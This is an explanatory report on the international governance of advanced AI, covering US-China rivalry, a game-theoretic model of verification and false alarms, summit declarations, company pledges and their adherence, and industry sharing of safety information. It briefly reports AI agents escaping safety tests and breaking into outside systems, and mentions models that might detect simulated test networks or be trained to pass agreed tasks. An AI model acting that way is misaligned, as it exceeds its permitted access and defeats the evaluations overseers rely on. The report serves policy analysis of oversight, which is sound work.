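# Norms, information sharing and dispute resolution in the international governance of advanced AI

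## Why rivals need shared rules, information and a way to settle disputes

The international governance of advanced AI is the attempt by states, companies and others to agree on how to build, test and release the most capable general-purpose AI systems. "Advanced AI" includes those systems and their successors, up to and beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most tasks. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would rename AI "super intelligence" in all official documents, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a survey of the month by the London law firm Fladgate.

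No treaty yet sets binding rules for developing advanced AI systems. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have got roughly as far as talking. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two had agreed to a bilateral dialogue, which was to meet by November. The US Treasury Secretary said that at a gathering in Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi Jinping asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Days earlier, the US government had moved to tighten limits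 on China's access to AI technology.

Each side might well be better off if both were more careful, but neither wants to be careful alone. Shared rules, shared information and a way to settle disputes are tools for getting out of that position.

### The parties

A frontier developer is a company or state laboratory that builds the most capable general-purpose models. The states that host these developers, above all the United States and China, make the laws that govern their companies and can watch each other through their intelligence services. They know less about the models than the companies do, and even less about the other country's models. They want to stay ahead, or at least not fall behind. When Trump agreed to an incident alert system with Xi in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times'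 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, had already found lawmakers in both countries backing away from more ambitious rules for large-scale AI, with each government anxious not to lose ground to the other.

States without frontier developers bear much of the risk from advanced AI but have few ways to control it. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health-statistics portal without authorisation. Britain hosts Google DeepMind, but the parent company is American, and the government's AI Security Institute tests new models only because developers let it. That same month, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, which Fladgate calls a first for a major model. These states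 can regulate what enters their markets, but their own restraint would change very little because the models are developed elsewhere.

Companies know the most about what their training runs produced, which tests their models failed and what recently went wrong, and they also set the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), writing as head of Anthropic, blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" and sorts the remedies by who can carry them out. A company can admit outside evaluators on its own. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress need the whole industry, and some of that coordination faces legal obstacles. Anything that covers China needs governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then proposes putting speed limits into law, which in effect means that a company will slow down if its competitors are legally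 required to do the same. It rejects a halt, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

There are good reasons to be suspicious when AI companies propose to coordinate. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies seeking antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation could look like "moat digging". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has a different objection, that developers already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace without coordination.

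Researchers in universities, non-profit evaluators and government institutes know how to test for dangerous abilities and check a developer's claims. But they do not control the chips or the models, and an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be cautious about criticising it. Their expertise is still hard to replace. Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors proved that a model scores below some limit on a risk test, someone would still have to show that the limit addresses the danger.

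### Why restraint alone does not appeal

States care about their position relative to rivals. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is positive and measures the strength of the rivalry. If only one state pauses, it becomes less secure every month as its rival advances, even though its own capability has not fallen. If both pause, the security of each stays the same.

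Pausing alone may also do little to make a state safer. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, if developed carelessly anywhere, would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. A state that is careful on its own bears the full burden of its caution and is still exposed to the danger from careless development elsewhere.

How long a leader can pause alone depends on how quickly its rival can catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader with a six-month lead over a follower that gets 81% of its early progress from ideas diffusing out of the leader's laboratories. If the leader stops, that source dries up as the gap closes, so the follower takes twelve months to catch up. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a full race. A twelve-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, and a twelve-month pause by both lowers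 it to 27%. The leader then has to end a lone pause, but a joint pause can continue, and at 24 months it lowers the chance to 7%. These figures rest on assumed inputs, and depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's program. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 79% even with a 24-month joint pause.

### The terms

A *norm* is a shared expectation of conduct, legally binding or not. Pre-release testing by Britain's institute was a norm among most major developers for about two years, and Anthropic could depart from it because no statute required the testing. A *regime* is the set of norms, procedures and bodies through which states and others govern one subject. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the meetings and committees that run it form a regime.

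A *binding instrument*, usually a treaty, creates duties under international law, so a state that breaches it commits a legal wrong. A *non-binding instrument*, such as a joint statement or a voluntary pledge, creates only political duties. Whether a text is binding is separate from whether anyone enforces it, and many treaties provide no penalty for a breach. Companies can also bind each other by contract under national law. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating such a contract to stress-test each other's commercial models.

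In a *multilateral* process, several states negotiate with each other, while a *multi-stakeholder* process also includes companies, researchers or civil society. The choice is awkward for AI because only states can make treaties, but companies have most of the information.

*Verification* means checking, by technical or human means, whether a party does what it agreed to do. Parties may accept the evidence this produces and still disagree about what the rule required, in which case they need another way to settle the disagreement. A *compliance procedure* is a process by which a treaty's own body finds out why a party is in breach and tries to bring it back into line. *Adjudication* is a binding decision on the dispute by a court or an arbitral tribunal.

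### An illustration: two rivals and a promise

The following model is an illustration. Its numbers keep the arithmetic simple and estimate nothing about real governments.

Two rivals promise to hold back, and time runs in periods of, say, three months. While both keep the promise, each is better off by b per period than if both raced. A side that races in secret gains a further g per period. The other side detects the cheating with probability q in each period, and once it does, both race permanently. Each side values a benefit next period at δ times the same benefit today. A low δ can mean that a side is impatient or that it expects the contest to end soon.

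A kept promise is worth b/(1−δ) in total. Cheating for one period brings g at once and puts the future at risk: with probability q the cheater loses everything from the next period on, which is worth δb/(1−δ). Restraint therefore holds if g is no larger than q times that amount, or

q ≥ g(1−δ)/(bδ).

Cheating for many periods in a row leads to the same condition. With b = 1, g = 3 and δ = 0.9, the future at stake is worth 9, so a detection rate of 3/9, or 0.33, is enough to deter cheating. With δ = 0.7, the future is worth only 2.33, less than the 3 gained from one period of cheating, so even certain detection is not enough. With these payoffs, detection can deter cheating only if δ is at least 0.75.

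Now add false alarms. Suppose that in each period there is a 10% chance that one side wrongly accuses the other and restraint collapses although both kept their word. This hurts twice. The promise is worth less, 5.26 instead of 10, because it probably won't last. And honesty protects less: cheating now raises the chance of collapse from 0.1 to q, where before it raised it from zero. At δ = 0.9 the required q goes up to about 0.73. For a false-alarm rate f the general condition is

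q ≥ g(1−δ)/(bδ) + f(1 + g/b).

| Discount factor δ | False alarms per period | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 20% | none suffices |
| 0.7 | none | none suffices |

When g is three times b, each additional percentage point of false alarms requires four more percentage points of detection. If false alarms occur more often than once in six periods, no detection rate is high enough to sustain the promise.

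Sharing information raises q because a government that receives incident reports and test results from the other side has more chances to notice inconsistencies. A dispute procedure lowers f because it lets governments ask questions, get answers and perhaps hear an outside opinion before a suspicion causes cooperation to collapse. Clear rules help with both, because two honest governments can read a vague promise differently and each conclude that the other has broken it.

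Information sharing and dispute resolution depend on each other. Collecting more information also turns up more facts that look suspicious, most of them innocent. A government that reacts to every one will catch more cheating but also disrupt more periods of honest compliance, and at four to one that easily does more harm than good. A procedure for separating violations from false alarms makes it safe to collect more information.

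But a dispute procedure also takes time, which the model leaves out and Gan includes. In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain a pause until month 18.9 if a wronged country can respond the moment it finds a violation. A one-month delay in responding lowers that limit to month 14.8, and a two-month delay lowers it to month 10.9, because computing power keeps accumulating during the pause and a secret program launched later catches up sooner. A dispute procedure that takes half a year would be useless in this example.

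Gan's is the closest published model to this illustration. In Gan's example, a country gets 3.2 from cheating successfully, 2.5 from joint restraint and 1.0 from an open race. A 32% chance of being caught in time makes cheating worth 2.5, the same as restraint, so any higher chance deters it. This figure is close to the illustration's 0.33 only by coincidence, because Gan's is the chance of a finding within a twelve-month window, in a single round of decisions. Gan also counts the cost of monitoring for both countries, which the illustration treats as free. Gan leaves out false findings and repeated renewal, which the illustration includes, but accepts that the first could make agreement harder and the second easier. A detection chance just above 32% would deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would still get away with it about 68% of the time.

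### Is cheating really tempting?

The analysis so far assumes that g is positive, meaning that each side would most like to race while the other holds back. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes this for a race to artificial superintelligence. It argues that such a race is so dangerous that each side prefers joint restraint even to racing alone, and races only out of fear that the other is doing so. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, in contrast to the prisoner's dilemma above. If the paper is right, g is negative, neither side needs to be deterred, and verification could be far from perfect as long as it gave each side enough confidence that the other was holding back.

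The disagreement depends on what leaders believe, and the public evidence is not reassuring. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." If he means that, he sees a large g and may not even see a positive b. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), if unsafe development carried no risk of ruin, two players who always developed unsafely would earn 68 each, while two safe players would earn 59 each. Restraint becomes the better joint outcome only when that risk exceeds about 13%. Governments that estimate a lower risk would see no joint gain from agreeing to restraint, which is one reason shared evidence on the size of the risk matters before anyone drafts a rule.

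### What the model leaves out

The illustration has two players, but real restraint would involve several states and several companies within them. An outsider who keeps racing reduces b for everyone who stopped. The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of members. If any accusation ends the arrangement and each of five members has a 3% chance per period of being wrongly accused, the chance of at least one false accusation per period is about 14%, close to the point where the promise fails.

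It also makes the players equal. The race experiment mainly found, as its title states, that falling behind drives unsafe development, so the follower may need closer watching. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that includes a case in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints. Gan's results on stakes also point to the follower. If the leader can expect 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. Rivals that are close in capability also have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs 4.4 months to catch up instead of twelve, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

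The illustration's most serious omission is the possibility of a decisive lead, because it assumes that a detected cheat goes back to an even race. If a few months of secret work could give one side a lead the other can never close, detection may come too late to matter. Gan finds that no finite amount of monitoring deters cheating between exact equals if merely passing the rival settles the contest. If settling it takes a twelve-month lead, a pause can hold until month 12.4. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses this idea to compare agreements, treating the most stable as the one under which defecting first adds the least to a party's chance of winning.

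A decisive lead also changes what rivals fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies a state approaching such a lead and a rival that might attack first to prevent it. The leading state has to convince its rival that it would not use the lead to undermine the rival's sovereignty. Counting chips or training runs cannot confirm this in advance, because the promise is about what the state will do after the race.

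## How shared norms are written, and whether they are kept

A norm for a new technology can pass through four stages: researchers publish a warning, companies make pledges, governments sign declarations, and finally somebody writes a rule precise enough for an outsider to check. For advanced AI, there are plenty of warnings, pledges and declarations but very few checkable rules. Rivals are left with vague promises, which makes them more likely to suspect violations that haven't happened.

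### Asilomar, 1975

The usual precedent is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as inserting tumour-virus DNA into bacteria, until they understood the risks better. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide how the work could resume.

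*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each class to a level of containment. It also listed experiments that nobody should do yet, such as growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product. Sixteen months after the conference, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, issued guidelines built on the statement. For riskier work, the NIH required a strain of bacteria weakened so that no more than one cell in 100 million could survive under specified conditions outside the laboratory.

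Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work, and the people running them mostly knew each other, which made them more likely to follow the rules. Enforcement by the funder, the NIH, helped even more. A laboratory that ignored the rules could lose its grants, and in 1981 the NIH penalised Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles who had used recombinant DNA on two patients without approval. The rules also imposed little burden. They delayed a biologist's work by some months, there was hardly any industry to lose money, and the NIH relaxed them within a few years as the danger came to look smaller.

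Frontier AI is nearly as concentrated. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes America's technology leaders squeezed around one White House table. But the companies' money comes from investors who want speed, and no public funder can cut off funding to a company that runs a dangerous experiment.

AI researchers' warnings also tend to address other people, whereas Berg and his colleagues asked scientists, themselves included, to stop doing particular things. In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to reach an international agreement on limits for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). By early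 December 2026, the closest thing to such an agreement was the understanding between Trump and Xi about humans in military decisions. *Pacing the Frontier*, another non-binding open letter, addressed the speed of development in July 2026, two months before Amodei's essays did.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023. The table lists their main texts and the pledge that companies made at the Seoul summit.

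| Text | Who signed | What it asks for | What it leaves open | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Cooperation on understanding the risks of frontier AI | What anyone should do about them | Nobody |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Shared criteria for judging severe risks | The level at which a risk becomes too high | Nobody |
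| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | A published safety framework; no model whose risks stay above a threshold | The thresholds, which each company sets | The company |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Almost everything about frontier risks | Nobody |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 governments and international organisations, including the US and China | Wider access to AI and voluntary cooperation on safety | The same | Nobody |

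Diplomats use qualifying phrases to limit what their governments commit to. At Bletchley, a smaller group of countries, without China, added a statement on safety testing, which the UK government published. The governments "recognise their increasing role" in ensuring external evaluation of frontier models, but only for models developed in their own countries and only in line with their own laws. They would work with other governments "as appropriate" and take account of international standards "where possible". A government that tested nothing would not breach the statement. Reactions to Britain's new AI Safety Institute varied accordingly. In a UK government press release, France promised to mobilise its testing facilities, while Germany was "interestedly taking notice".

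Ministers got closer to a rule in Seoul. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, they singled out models that could evade human oversight, act without human approval or help non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons. They also planned to work out criteria for when such abilities pose an unacceptable risk, with the next summit in mind. That summit, in Paris, produced a statement without thresholds. Its hosts had shifted the emphasis from safety to investment and access, and the New Delhi summit continued that shift.

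The companies in Seoul promised more than the ministers did. The UK government announced that 16 of them, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, had agreed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. Each was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. These commitments went further than a statement of values, but they left each company to write its own rule and judge whether it had complied.

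### Three texts from autumn 2026

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped from safety tests and broken into real systems. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported, the signatories came from 21 countries and the European Commission, and they made three demands:

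- Developers should adopt transparent safety measures, including mandatory tests before release, and give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional bodies should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get expert help.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

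Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call neither specifies the thresholds nor creates the testing regime, so the tests are "mandatory" only if some government passes a law. The signatories could pass such laws for their own markets, and the European Commission represents a large one. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, Aguirre (2026) welcomed such calls in *Statement* and urged every country to go further, with licences for developers, criminal liability for executives and no market access for companies that fail basic safety requirements.

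Eight days later Trump and six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. In the one-page Accord, each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*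 (2026).

The Accord is legally voluntary, but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump considers it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it creates no common auditor and no single method of testing. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves, and three of them plan to form a standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

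CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the administration and the companies added dates in December. Each company was to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet and review compliance by the same day. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. The December text also refers to models accessing systems in "unexpected" ways, where the Accord used "unintended", so a company that expected its model to break into a system could claim to have met the later version.

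Even so, the Accord is easier to check than the Call. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. The auditor's findings are harder to check, because the auditor works for the company and reports to its board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish anything.

The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are less demanding. King Charles III had brought AI executives to his Scottish residence in September. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the foundation, a British charity, then facilitated confidential discussions whose contributors included participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The ten principles, listed in full in Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), include that prudence at the frontier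 is common sense, that power must not go unchecked and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. One line quoted by The National is closer to a duty, stating that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". It does not define a proportionate share or specify who should have foreseen which harms.

Nobody checks whether the principles are followed, and the foundation did not intend them as regulation. The King told his guests that the principles could never be "the final word" and asked for help putting them into practice, according to LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads an association for safe AI, welcomed the principles but thought recent cyberattacks showed why companies could not go on deciding alone.

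The companies do say that absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems will require an international agreement, which is a useful admission. These closely match the dangers that ministers listed in Seoul two and a half years earlier. People who disagree about most of AI policy seem to agree fairly well on which dangers to worry about, but they have not said how much risk is too much. The Seoul ministers left that to a later summit, the Call's signatories left it to the UN, and the Accord's signatories left it to future meetings.

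Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to the Associated Press article *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

### Rewriting a pledge as a rule

In Seoul, companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if its risks "cannot be sufficiently mitigated", but people could honestly disagree about what each important word means. A similar disagreement arose in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March, calling the release "experimental", and did not publish the usual safety documentation until some weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Whether it did depends partly on whether an experimental release counts as deployment, which the companies did not settle in Seoul.

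A testable version might look like this. It covers only one risk, the break-ins mentioned in the Accord, and its numbers are placeholders because the parties would have to negotiate the real ones.

> A developer shall not give a new model to anyone outside the company, under any label, or connect it to the internet, until an evaluator from the agreed list has run it 300 times on the agreed tasks in a simulated network, with the safeguards it will have in use. If the model enters a system outside the written scope of its task in any run, the developer shall withhold it and submit a changed version. The evaluator shall report the number of failures to all parties within ten days.

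The phrase "under any label" covers experimental releases. The text mentions the internet because agents in an OpenAI test run hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, before any release was being considered. A number has replaced the word "sufficiently". A model that breaks out in 1% of its runs has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 runs without a failure, so the test would catch it about 95% of the time.

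But the test also stops better models. A model that breaks out only once in a thousand runs would still fail about 26% of the time, and if its developer's rivals read a failure as evidence of recklessness, the rule creates the kind of false alarm described in the illustration of two rivals. Adding runs reduces both errors but makes the test longer. With 1,000 runs and up to four failures allowed, the 1% model passes about 3% of the time and the better model fails only about 0.4% of the time.

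Testing cannot establish whether one break-in per thousand runs is acceptable. A popular model might do a million such tasks a day, which would mean a thousand break-ins a day at that rate. Choosing the acceptable rate is a political decision, as Baker and colleagues observed about risk tests in general.

Precise rules also have drawbacks. The rule above does not cover biological weapons, which the vague pledge did, at least in principle. A developer could train a model to behave well on the agreed tasks, and a capable model might detect that the network is a simulation. The Asilomar scientists faced a simpler form of this problem, since a laboratory could stay within the limit on bacterial cultures by growing nine litres. Their rules kept working because a standing NIH committee revised them often. A testable rule for AI would also need someone to revise it, and its tasks would probably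 become outdated much faster than the culture limits did.

### The record on adherence

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects including outside testing, information sharing and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024 and gave a company a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

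The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average in that area was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

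Four of the 30 indicators concern information sharing. A company earns one point each for sharing information with other companies, sharing it with governments, having a forum or other mechanism for sharing, and using that mechanism to share information about risks. These are hard to score from public documents, because a company that privately warned a rival about a dangerous flaw would earn nothing unless it also published the fact. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything and that a company may not be free to disclose what it told a government.

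The 53% score measures evidence of compliance more than compliance itself, so the true rate could well be higher. The commitments could also have had less influence than the score suggests, because some companies would have tested their models anyway. The study has no comparison group, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report six months after signing, partly to find out what they changed.

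Some of the trouble came from how the White House commitments were drafted. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company whose models always trailed the leader's had no obligations under them. When more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. Several commitments also made little sense for companies that mostly don't build models and so have few model weights to protect.

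The twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments were all supposed to publish a safety framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the original deadline.

The Future of Life Institute regularly publishes an AI Safety Index, most recently in summer 2026. Its reviewers grade companies on safety practice as a whole, so a company can get a bad grade without having broken a promise. In the December 2025 edition, they assessed eight developers on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI came top with a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of far more capable systems. The institute campaigns for its own view of what companies should do, but the pattern in its grades fits the White House study. The best-known developers do clearly better than the rest, and all the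 companies are weakest where compliance would be most burdensome.

A company can also withdraw a pledge without breaking it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor and Transformer reported that month. It now promises to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that a unilateral commitment made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

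His reason is what the economics of pausing alone would predict. The old promise was hardest to keep when it mattered most, with a dangerous model and close rivals, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. The change did not clearly violate the Seoul commitments either, because each signatory had written its own framework and could write another. Seven months later, Amodei was asking for speed limits in law. This could be read as an attempt to restore a restraint the company could not keep up alone, this time binding its competitors too, though a less generous reader would note that the company had dropped the version that bound only itself.

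### Stepping stone or substitute?

Voluntary norms can prepare the ground for law. In 1989 two UN agencies started a voluntary procedure under which countries could refuse imports of hazardous chemicals before they were shipped. After nine years of practice, governments turned it into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention. In a smaller example from AI, the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul became a legal duty in California in September 2025, when the governor signed SB 53. Large frontier developers must publish a framework and follow it, and a violation can cost them up to a million dollars. They may still change the framework, but must publish the new version with their reasons.

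The voluntary stage is useful in such cases because companies try out different methods and learn what an evaluation costs, and legislators can then copy what worked. Companies that already comply also have a reason to want the law, since it puts the same burden on their rivals. Pledges can outlast binding rules. Wang and colleagues note that the 2023 commitments survived when a new administration rescinded the executive order on AI that followed them.

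However, a pledge can remove the pressure that would have produced a law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise may make a company seem to have acted when it has changed nothing. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) studied the safety programme that American chemical companies set up after the Bhopal disaster. They found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. At the time, it had no outside audits or real penalties, so a poor performer could join to improve its reputation.

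Asilomar supports both arguments. The scientists' statement led to enforceable guidelines within sixteen months. But the guidelines bound only federally funded laboratories, and private companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and passed none, partly because scientists argued that the guidelines were enough. These gaps did little harm because the danger turned out to be small, which can't be assumed for AI.

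The Accord could lead to regulation or delay it. Its signatories concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sees it as a step away from regulation. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of models before release, and by September he was endorsing corporate "self-policing". The Accord's effect will depend largely on whether the companies publish the minimum standards due in January 2027. If they do, a legislature can turn the standards into a statute, and a foreign government can see what American developers consider the least they should do. If the companies keep the standards internal, the Accord will mostly serve as a reason to delay regulation.

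### The American objection

The Trump administration accepts promises of this kind from US companies but not from an international body. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by such bodies to take central control of AI. A year later, in the week of the Call, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre. His supporters use "globalist" as a term of abuse for such schemes, but there are serious arguments behind their objection.

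One concern is who would bear the losses from international rules. All six companies that signed the Accord are American, and no country that signed the Call hosts a developer of comparable rank. In an international body with one vote per country, a majority could slow down an industry whose profits and military value belong mostly to others, and American voters could not remove the officials who wrote the rules.

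The same rules might also constrain some countries more than others. Courts, journalists, Congress and their own unhappy employees scrutinize US developers, and much of what the world knows about the break-ins of 2026 comes from the companies' own disclosures. A Chinese laboratory that broke the same rule might never have to admit it. Until other governments can detect such violations, a promise constrains the more open country more.

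Sceptics can also find some evidence in the summits. After four of them, no government can say at what point a model becomes too dangerous to release, and an American official may reasonably ask what the United States would have gained by signing the Paris statement.

These arguments are mostly about who decides and who checks, and they leave room for other kinds of shared rules. The United States signed the declarations at Bletchley and New Delhi, and it has agreed to talk to China about AI. Its objection also has a downside for Americans, who are as exposed as anyone to an agent that escapes from a laboratory abroad. A rule like the 300-run test would address much of the complaint about sovereignty. American evaluators could test American models in the United States and share only the number of failures, without involving a world body. The United States would still have to find out whether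 a Chinese developer had submitted its most capable model.

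## How AI companies share safety information with one another

A developer is usually the first to learn that something is wrong with its model. Its rivals may well have the same problem, because they train their models in similar ways and attract the same attackers. If one company's agent (a model that acts through other software) finds a way out of a test network, other companies would want to know before their own agents do the same. But a company that warns them may help a competitor or have to admit a mistake.

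### What a company gives away

Companies can usefully share at least four kinds of information. A vulnerability is a weakness in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak, which is an input that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A threat is an attempt to steal a model, manipulate it or access it without permission. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but caused no harm. The table gives a rough judgement of the disadvantages to a company of sharing each kind.

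| What the company shares | Trade secrets | Liability | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on its model | Some: rivals learn how its safeguards work | It can no longer claim ignorance of the flaw | Small, if other models have the same flaw |
| Accounts that a criminal group uses | Few | Mostly customer privacy | Small: the company is the victim |
| A dangerous capability in an unreleased model | Many: rivals learn how far it has got | Serious, if it releases the model and someone misuses it | Mixed: the news also advertises the model |
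| An agent that almost broke into another company | Some, about its tests and computer systems | Small at first, larger if the same thing later does harm | Large: the company looks careless |

A company's legal risk from sharing safety information depends on what happens later. If a company privately warns its rivals about a flaw and the flaw injures someone six months later, the victim's lawyers can demand the warning as evidence that the company knew. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that sharing loses its value if companies fear it will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm.

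Near misses are probably the most useful of the four to other companies, because nobody outside would otherwise hear of them. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, points out that the usual system for reporting software flaws, which ends with a numbered flaw and a patch, doesn't suit agents. When an agent uses access it should not have had, there may be nothing to patch, only a pattern of behaviour for others to watch for.

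### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main private channel between American developers. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the non-profit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

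Before sharing information, a member has to fit it into one of three categories: vulnerabilities, threats or "capabilities of concern". Capabilities of concern include help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and a model's ability to act autonomously. Near misses have no category of their own. An agent's escape might count as evidence of autonomy, but only if the member chose to present it that way.

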